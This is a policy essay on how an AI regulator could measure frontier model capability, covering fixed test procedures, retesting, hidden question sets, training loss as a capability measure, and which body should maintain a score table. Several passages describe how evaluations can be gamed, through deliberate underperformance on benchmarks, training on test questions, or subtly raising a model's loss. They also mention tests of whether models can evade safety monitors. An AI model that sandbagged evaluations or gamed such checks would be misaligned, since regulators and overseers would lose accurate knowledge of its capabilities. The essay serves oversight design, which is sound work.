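The proposal's basic safeguard is a fixed test procedure, which stops developers from choosing the prompt or number of attempts that suits them. It costs little because the regulator can supply the testing software. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider deliberately poor testing unlikely on question-and-answer benchmarks, where the instructions are detailed, but easier on agent tests. However, any elicitation mistakes in a fixed procedure recur in every test, and the procedure doesn't specify which version of the model the developer has to test. The rules should require testing the strongest version on sale, at its highest setting.

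Retesting by the authority catches false or selective reports. Under the proposal, the authority's result replaces the developer's if the authority gets substantially better performance with the same methods. This rule covers only scores that are too low. It should also cover scores that are too high, because an inflated score on the reference model can release other companies. CAISI already uses both its own results and the developer's in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

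The authority could retest a random sample of models, plus every model near the threshold, for much less than the cost of testing them all. But a retest on the same questions can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will score well no matter who runs the test. It also can't expose a model that its developer has trained to do badly on those questions.

A ban on training on test questions addresses both of those problems. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid such training whether it raises or lowers the score. The ban lets the authority punish a company, but somebody first has to prove a violation. A developer can also get around it by writing thousands of similar questions and training on those. Forbidding that as well would be difficult, since practice on mathematics problems is a normal way to improve at mathematics. Compliance would also be laborious, as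 developers would have to search trillions of words of training data for test questions, including translated and reworded ones.

Statistical checks are the cheapest way to look for violations. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* matches a model's output against the test, which can provide strong evidence of leakage. But even strict matching can mislead. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce the second from the first. The 2025 paper on reasoning models also found contamination detection fragile, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. For deliberate underperformance, the authority could look for scores far below what a model's other results predict. This would sometimes cast suspicion on an honest developer with an unusually specialised model, so an unexpectedly low score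 should lead to a retest rather than a penalty.

Whistleblowers can provide evidence that no test can, because they may know why a score is low. OpenAI says that without access to a model's reasoning, it is hard to tell conclusively whether poor performance is intentional or shows a lack of ability. An engineer who saw instructions to lower the score could settle the question. The authority would have to do little more than investigate reports and protect the people who make them, but it can't count on receiving any, because few employees may know about a manipulation. Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious.

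### Public tests or secret ones?

Secret questions would solve several of these problems, but they conflict with how the AI Act works. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities. If benchmark scores defined that condition, providers would need to be able to calculate their own. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want all the questions to be available for download if providers test themselves. They also suggest that the authority keep hidden test sets to detect overfitting (learning a particular test rather than the skill) and deliberate underperformance.

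A much higher score on the public questions than on the hidden ones suggests contamination, and a much lower score suggests that the developer trained the model to fail the public questions. For this comparison, the two sets need to be equally hard, which the authority can check by seeing whether other models score about the same on both.

The question sets also have to be large. If a model gets about half the questions right and each set has 198 questions, the standard error of the gap between its scores on two sets is about 5 points. A gap would then have to be about 10 points to exceed the 95% margin, and most of the gains in *LeakScale* were smaller than that. For a 5-point gap to exceed the margin, each set would need about 770 questions.

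Secret questions don't stay secret for long if the authority has to send them to a developer's servers. It can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on its own computers. For closed models, it would need a secure facility or an enforceable promise that the developer won't record the questions, and should assume that some will leak anyway. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors, so faults may last longer than in a public test. (Secrecy raises a separate problem of accountability if a company can't see the test that classified its model.)

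Very recent questions avoid part of the conflict. OpenAI built a cybersecurity test from software flaws from the previous three months to reduce the risk that the answers were in GPT-6 Astra's training data. The authority could publish such questions on the day of the test, and they could not have been in the training data of any model completed before then. But the authority would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to link each new set to the old scale.

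A workable compromise is to use the public set for notification and the hidden set for the decision. If the threshold is 70, for example, providers might have to notify the authority once their model scores 65 on the public set, and the authority would then test the model on the hidden set. Some providers would notify it unnecessarily. The authority would also have to test some models that score below 65, especially those with high training compute or strong results elsewhere, because a provider could otherwise avoid the hidden test by deliberately lowering its model's public score.

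Each year the authority could release the used hidden questions, except the anchor questions, as the next public practice set and write new ones to replace them. The anchor questions would be safest if used only on models that the authority can run on its own computers or in a secure facility.

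## Could training loss replace an aggregate benchmark score?

Many of the problems described so far come from using test questions, which leak and eventually become too easy. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by training loss, which doesn't require test questions. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures suggesting that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

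### What loss measures

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text, so lower is better. To compare models fairly, testers measure this loss on held-out text, which the developer kept out of the training data.

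Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the text, the tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here, p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, and so on. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its loss is 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, or 2.8 in this case. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Because one number determines the other, people in this debate use "loss", "log-perplexity" and "perplexity" almost interchangeably.

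Loss appeals to regulators because it is a single number, so nobody has to weight mathematics against programming. It also has no maximum score for the leading models to bunch up against. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. (There is a minimum, since no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is.)

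Developers can also estimate loss early, because it falls predictably as they increase a model's size, training data and compute (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). A regulator could therefore get a forecast of the loss before the main training run and a measurement of it before post-training, when there is no finished model to benchmark.

Training compute is also available early, but it doesn't reflect better training methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that many used far less. These figures are well below the 10^27 that EconoTimes gave for today's leading models. The American thresholds of 10^26 may therefore miss some of these Claude models,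 though their low training loss would still be visible.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

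These limits would slow down development, whereas a regulator's threshold would determine which models are subject to extra duties. Both require a number that tracks capability, so the same evidence is relevant to both.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model, measured on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's codebase. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in just over seven weeks as it previously did in a year.

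Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed most of that improvement.

Since early 2026 the mismatch has reversed. Loss has fallen much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR says it reviewed its note on this less thoroughly than its usual research.

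The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, partly because OpenAI used only code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of text.

He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model gives a short phrase a probability of 0.25. If the tokenizer splits the phrase into two tokens, the loss averages 0.69 per token. If it treats the phrase as one token, the loss is 1.39, although the model predicted the phrase equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

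### Kaplan's comparison with benchmark scores

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in return. He then compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
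|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If a point means roughly the same on this index as on Epoch AI's, that gap equals well over a year of progress at the recent pace. Most of the gain came from RL, whose effects don't show up in pretraining loss. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

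A limit on loss could therefore restrict the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A legal threshold at the same value would have put extra duties only on GPT-4.5.

Kaplan has a commercial interest in the outcome because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and the index is Anthropic's own. But the main point still looks sound, because the loss figures come from OpenAI and Epoch AI's public index shows a similar gap, with GPT-4o at about 129 and o3 at 147.

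The table also contains some evidence in favour of loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Similarly, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but no upper bound. A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, at least after ordinary post-training, but a model with a higher loss could also be capable, because its developer may have improved it a great deal through RL.

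### How much do models improve at the same loss?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November, Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress in models is not reflected in their loss. Ivanov used open-weight models because anyone can download them and measure their loss on the same text. The sample contained 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine.

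The study fitted this equation, where a, b and c are constants:

ECI score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The value of c is the rate at which scores rise over time among models with the same loss. It was estimated at 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the scores of the best open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%).

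Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous material, using three data sets for each. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the loss for different tokenizers. The three types of text gave similar results, which weakens the objection that OpenAI tested only on code. Limiting the analysis to models from a single laboratory changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

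If the result applied to closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially under a cap. The developers in the sample were free to improve their base models. If a cap prevented that, they would presumably put more money and staff into post-training, and scores at a fixed loss could rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Scores could also rise more slowly, if post-training gains depend on better base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call that dependence unclear, but think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

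The result also means that a legal threshold based on loss would go out of date. Suppose models with a loss of 0.85 score 150 on the ECI this year, and the threshold is set at that loss. If the study's trend held, models with the same loss would score about 157 next year, and some models with a higher loss would reach 150 without being covered. The regulator would have to raise the loss threshold regularly to keep covering models of the same ability, and would need benchmarks to know by how much.

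### How a limit on loss could go wrong

Developers could game a limit on loss by raising a model's loss while keeping it capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this at once, so a developer would need a subtler method. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand, its average loss would rise by about 0.02, which is most of the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

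Few customers ever see a model's pretraining loss, so a developer could make the loss look worse without hurting sales. The proposal for the Joint Research Centre relied on reputation to discourage low benchmark scores, which would barely work here. Auditors would have to read the training code, examine the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a company might have good technical reasons for a choice that worsens ordinary loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

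A limit could also change how companies build models. Kaplan expects it to push them towards smaller base models with heavier RL, which may be less safe given concerns about how RL shapes a model's behaviour. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly criticises AI laws for mostly assuming that larger-scale pretraining was the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI, so a law that assumed the opposite would also be outdated.

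Companies could meanwhile keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed, causing a sudden jump in ability. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, especially alongside limits on other kinds of progress.

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but wants any limits to use several other measures together:

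- a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

This would cover the gains from RL that training loss doesn't measure. But it would also bring back the problems of benchmark weights, worn-out tests and revised scores, so it can complement a well-run table of benchmarks but not replace it.

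### What loss can do for a regulator

Training loss can't replace the aggregate score in a law like the EU's AI Act, which classifies models by what they can do. Officials also can't learn much about specific dangers from a model's loss. If they know it is 0.85, for example, they still don't know whether the model can break into a computer. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

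Training loss would work better as a second presumption beside training compute. A provider whose base model fell below a set loss would have to notify the authority and submit the finished model for testing. GPT-4.5 would have met that condition at 0.89, and OpenAI could then have used its benchmark results to argue that it was less capable than o3. A high loss should not exempt a model from the class, since o3 also had a high loss.

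Loss could also help catch deliberate underperformance. If a model predicts text far better than its rivals but gets only average benchmark scores, the authority has reason to retest it, though the gap may only mean that the model had little reinforcement learning.

### What a shared test text would change

Loss values can't yet be compared across companies, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan says only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared, not their heights. A loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's code has no meaning for Claude or Gemini, so a regulator couldn't write it into a rule.

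An outside body could fix this by keeping a text secret, having every developer's base model predict it, and measuring the loss per character. Officials could then apply one threshold to everyone and compare companies' base models directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a data set fairly easily. They also note that Pachocki's post doesn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit.

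The text could be long enough to make sampling error very small. If per-token loss had a standard deviation of 2 and tokens were independent, a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.002. The real error would be larger because tokens from the same document are correlated. But adding documents is much cheaper than writing more graduate-level science questions.

Replacing the text would also be easier than replacing a benchmark, because an old model still gets a meaningful loss on any new text, whereas it scores zero on a test that is too hard for it. The outside body could run old and new models on both the old and new texts and link the two scales. It would have to allow for the text's age, because a model trained in 2024 will predict an article about the events of 2026 badly, however capable it is.

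Somebody would still have to choose the text, and that choice works like a set of benchmark weights. A text consisting entirely of code gives code a weight of 100%, and one mostly in English favours developers who train mostly on English. Ivanov's results suggest that broad mixes produce similar results, while results from single data sets agree less reliably. The body should therefore use several kinds of text and publish the proportions.

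Secrecy would matter as much as it does for benchmarks, because a developer that obtained the text could train on it and lower its model's loss. Keeping the text secret would not stop a developer from building its model to predict badly. Measuring loss on a closed model also requires the base model's probabilities, which ordinary customers don't get, so the outside body would need to work inside the laboratories or have the models brought to a secure facility.

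## Who should maintain the table?

A secret test text needs a keeper outside the laboratories, and so does a table of benchmark scores. The work divides into five tasks:

- Choosing the tests takes knowledge of the field and no stake in which company does well.
- Running the tests takes engineers, computing power and access to the models.
- Computing the scores is cheap, and anyone who has the raw results can check the answer.
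- Publishing the scores takes a lasting archive and the right to print the results.
- Deciding the legal consequences takes public authority.

Only the last task has to stay with the regulator. The other four could go to a public laboratory, a non-profit, a company that sells test results, or even the developers.

### The regulator

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other candidates lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can therefore test a model even if the developer would rather keep it out of the table, whereas a research group can test only what a developer sells, gives away or agrees to share. A company that disagrees with a classification also knows whom to take to court.

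The 36 people in Stan's headline are the staff of the Office's evaluation unit, and they are enough to run ordinary benchmarks. At the upper limit in the proposal for the Joint Research Centre, testing 40 models on six benchmarks takes 720 working days, or 1,440 a year with two rounds. At 220 working days per person a year, that is six or seven people, a little under a fifth of the unit. But the unit would also have to write hidden questions, investigate suspiciously low scores and test for dangerous skills, all of which take more expertise than running a question set.

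An office that both picks the tests and enforces the law also has a conflict of interest, because it can choose tests to suit its enforcement. If it is short of staff, it has a reason to prefer tests that keep the regulated class small. During a trade dispute, a foreign government that wanted its companies left out would have to pressure only one institution. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the arrangement can cause trouble because a company just above the threshold will suspect that the tests were chosen unfairly.

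### What public measurement bodies already publish

CAISI, the US testing centre within NIST, already produces something close to a regulatory table, though no law depends on it. In May, CAISI (2026) published aggregate scores comparing DeepSeek V4 with other models, on a scale built from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a similar scale built from 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and a separate one for cybersecurity.

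CAISI uses a simpler version of the item response theory behind Epoch AI's index. It gives each task a difficulty but no slope, and it uses results on individual tasks rather than each benchmark's total. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time.

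Without slopes, every task counts equally. CAISI mentions no reweighting, so the 489 software problems it takes from SWE-bench Verified probably have about eight times the influence of its 58 problems from a Stanford mathematics contest. CAISI's choice of tests also looks dated, because all five models in the results table scored at least 95% on each of its three mathematics benchmarks.

The testing itself was careful and avoided several of the errors in the Joint Research Centre proposal's table. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings that the developer, Z.ai, recommends. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the setup. On the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

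CAISI also had access that most outsiders lack. It tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide the models' capabilities. Such tests matter for a law under which safeguards generally don't take a model out of the class.

CAISI also has private tests. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not released, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of about three standard errors. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

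More of this access may come before release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before launch, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. A developer that dislikes the results could presumably decline to renew its agreement, but it would have to obey a regulator's order.

CAISI's mandate is a problem for a European regulator. Its web page lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and an EU threshold is foreign regulation of mostly American technology. CAISI may score models honestly, but the Commission could hardly let an agency with that duty decide which American companies the AI Act covers most strictly. The Commission could still use CAISI's results to check its own.

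A government can also change what a public body is for. According to NIST, CAISI dates from June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established the US AI Safety Institute under that name. NIST's website now uses the name CAISSI, because the administration has renamed AI "super intelligence". The body has kept evaluating new models throughout, which counts in its favour, but a body whose purpose can change with an election is a risky choice to maintain a table that must last for years.

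Britain's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, free software for running AI tests that both CAISI and Epoch AI use, and has tested models with its American counterpart. Because the institute is not a regulator, it gains nothing from a larger or smaller class of regulated models, but it also cannot compel access. Britain is outside the EU, so the Commission would again be relying on another government. Sharing the institute's software would be easier to accept than sharing authority with it, because anyone can inspect the code.

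The Joint Research Centre has the opposite problem, because it belongs to the Commission. It has relevant experience, since its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency gives technical help to the officials who enforce the EU's online platform rules. Scientists who report to a different department would have less reason to bend the tests than the enforcement staff. A company could still object that both departments answer to the same commissioners. The Joint Research Centre seems so far to have released studies on classifying AI models, but not scores.

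### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000, and continuously since 2017. Developers send compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers using photographs the developers never see. The photographs come from sources such as visa applications and police records. NIST charges nothing and publishes error rates under each developer's name. Companies from China and Russia take part alongside American ones.

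The program limits how often a developer can submit a new version. In the test that compares one photograph with another, the limit is once every four months. This prevents the selective reporting seen on Chatbot Arena.

NIST doesn't set a passing score for face recognition software, but others have set one using its results. A 2022 Virginia law lets police use face recognition only if the software has reached at least 98% true positives on a relevant data set in a NIST report. The Commission and a separate maintainer might divide the work the same way, with the Commission setting the threshold and the maintainer running the tests.

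The Virginia law also shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. That clause doesn't fix the false positive rate, and without that a true positive rate means little, because software can recognise more genuine matches by accepting more false ones. The law also refers to the program by a name that NIST changed in 2023. A legislature that relies on somebody else's table has to specify which number it means and what happens when the maintainer changes something.

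Two features of the face recognition tests would be hard to copy. Face recognition companies want to score well, while an AI developer near a legal threshold may want to score badly. Face recognition companies can also send their products to the government without much worry, whereas the weights of a leading language model are among its developer's most valuable secrets.

NIST is now trying a similar approach with AI more generally. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and developers submit models to be tested on it (NIST, 2026). NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty. It eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it started with three and had results from one model.

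The three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, which warn that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Participation is voluntary, and NIST promises to handle submitted models as controlled government information. If large developers come to trust that protection, the program could solve the access problem for secret tests, but it won't be able to classify general-purpose models for years.

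### Non-profits and universities

Epoch AI probably comes closest to maintaining a general table already. It can often add results on the day a model comes out, according to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). For tests it runs itself, it stores the prompt, answer and mark for every question, and lets readers look through most of these records. A company that disputed its score could see which answers its model lost points for.

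Epoch AI also gives an example of why independent runs are useful. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55% (± 3 points). Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, and notes that developers often don't say what prompt and temperature they used. A ten-point difference on that test changes the aggregate score by 0.33 under the formula in the Joint Research Centre proposal, more than six times the gap between the aggregate scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

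Even Epoch AI can't publish everything. It has withheld its records for MATH Level 5 during discussions about copyright, and it shows model answers for only ten FrontierMath questions. It also has no results of its own for models that a company uses only internally, because it can't run them. A public authority would face the same copyright problem but could do more to get results for internal models.

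Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) shows what a university can contribute. When it started in 2022, the average model had results on only about 18% of HELM's core tests. The Stanford team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that to 96%. A university has scientific credibility and no product to sell, but students and researchers on short contracts do much of the work and then leave. Academic careers also reward creating a new benchmark more than updating an old one.

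Non-profits and universities still need money, and much of the money in this field comes from AI companies. Epoch AI says its benchmarking relies mainly on philanthropic grants and donations, with some dedicated grants and commissioned work. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test.

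OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It then withheld the solutions to 50 problems to check whether a model did equally well on those.

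OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% for o3. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released and published a score of about 10%. The two tests probably differed in the version of the model and the computing power it used, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. But Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed a company that had paid it, which is reassuring about the results, though not about the disclosure.

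Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This was disclosed, and there is no sign that it affected the formula. Later changes to the index are more of a concern. Adding image tests tends to raise the scores of Google's models relative to Anthropic's, so a maintainer funded by Google would struggle to convince Anthropic that it had added one for scientific reasons. A maintainer whose scores have legal effect should take no money from the companies in the table, except through a compulsory fee that a public body collects and passes on.

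### Commercial publishers

Artificial Analysis can afford to test models continuously because businesses pay for its data. It also has good reason to replace tests that have become too easy, since customers won't pay for a ranking on which all the leading models tie. Its index went through several versions in 2026, while the Commission adopted no delegated act on benchmarks.

But its customers include AI companies. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, began as a university project, became a company in 2025 and sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks. Either business could favor a client without changing a score, by being slow to drop a test that the client does well on.

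Financial regulators have faced this problem before. From the 1970s, American regulators used credit ratings from a few approved private agencies to decide, for example, how much capital a firm needed against the bonds it owned. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and in 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

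A company can also lose interest. Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on thousands of benchmarks, belonged to Meta from 2019. Meta closed it in July 2025, and for a time its address led only to a software archive. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025 after testing more than 13,000 models, because its tests were becoming obsolete and it didn't want developers to keep optimising for them. That was sensible for a free service, but a law that referred to the leaderboard would have been left without an up-to-date table within months.

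Any outside maintainer, commercial or not, should therefore have to hand over its raw results, code and hidden questions if it stops maintaining the table. Epoch AI already licenses its own data for anyone to copy and reuse with credit, so a regulator could at least preserve the published scores. But the questions belong to the people who wrote them, and the regulator would need their permission to continue testing.

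### Developers, and outsiders who work inside them

Developers can test a model months before anyone else sees it, and they have the best idea of which prompts and tools bring out its abilities. They also build good tests. OpenAI created FrontierScience, one of the benchmarks CAISI uses. OpenAI also exposed the faults in both of the software tests it had recommended.

Some developers already publish measurements of themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said that outside evaluators would monitor such figures.

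A recent case shows why the outsiders are necessary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a less definite confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but "not yet 2" and 1.97 give readers quite different impressions. A developer reporting a benchmark score just below a legal threshold would be similarly tempted to round in its own favour.

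METR could see this because Anthropic gave it access. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

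The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, or because its earlier scores were too low. A regulator that relied on one company's index would have got a noticeably different answer from one that included several developers' models.

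The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but any company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything.

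Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic cancelled a planned check partway through of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities. Computing power was one of the three things Anthropic had said the public should be able to follow.

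Still, the arrangement produced criticism that readers of the public documents could not have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but this rule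 doesn't cover friendships or future jobs.

METR's findings, published after Gyges wrote, weaken the suggestion that METR would be too close to Anthropic to contradict it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, and METR acknowledges that it might lose future access if it criticises redactions. A maintainer whose scores create legal duties can't depend on access that the company it scores can withdraw.

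Redactions would do less damage if the testers had the regulator's powers behind them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened reports while giving the full ones to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as an American board does for the accountants who audit listed companies.

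A benchmark table also needs less secrecy than METR's assessment did. A released model's scores reveal very little about how its developer built it, so the maintainer could publish all the scores and keep only the hidden questions and training details confidential.

Evaluation with inside access takes a lot of staff time, though. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks at one company on one main question. Repeating that twice a year at ten developers would take about 12 full-time people, a third of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Most models in a table need only ordinary testing, so it makes sense to reserve such in-depth work for models near the threshold and scores that look suspicious.

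### One maintainer, several tables or divided roles?

A single maintainer produces one official score, and companies know where to send complaints. But the table's accuracy then depends entirely on that body's internal checks. Any second group that tested DeepSeek-R1 would have noticed the faulty test run that put the model in 31st place in the proposal's table. If the maintainer lost its funding or its independence, nothing would be there to replace it.

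Competing tables catch such mistakes. Suppose three tables each misclassify a borderline model 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the errors would overlap, because the maintainers use many of the same tests. Epoch AI and CAISI both use GPQA Diamond, for example, and if that test leaked, several tables would be wrong in the same direction.

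Tables that measure different things will also disagree, even when none is wrong. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the leading models, while Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months. A company would cite whichever table left it out of the class. The law would therefore have to specify in advance which table counts, or how to combine them. The others would then serve as a check on the official table.

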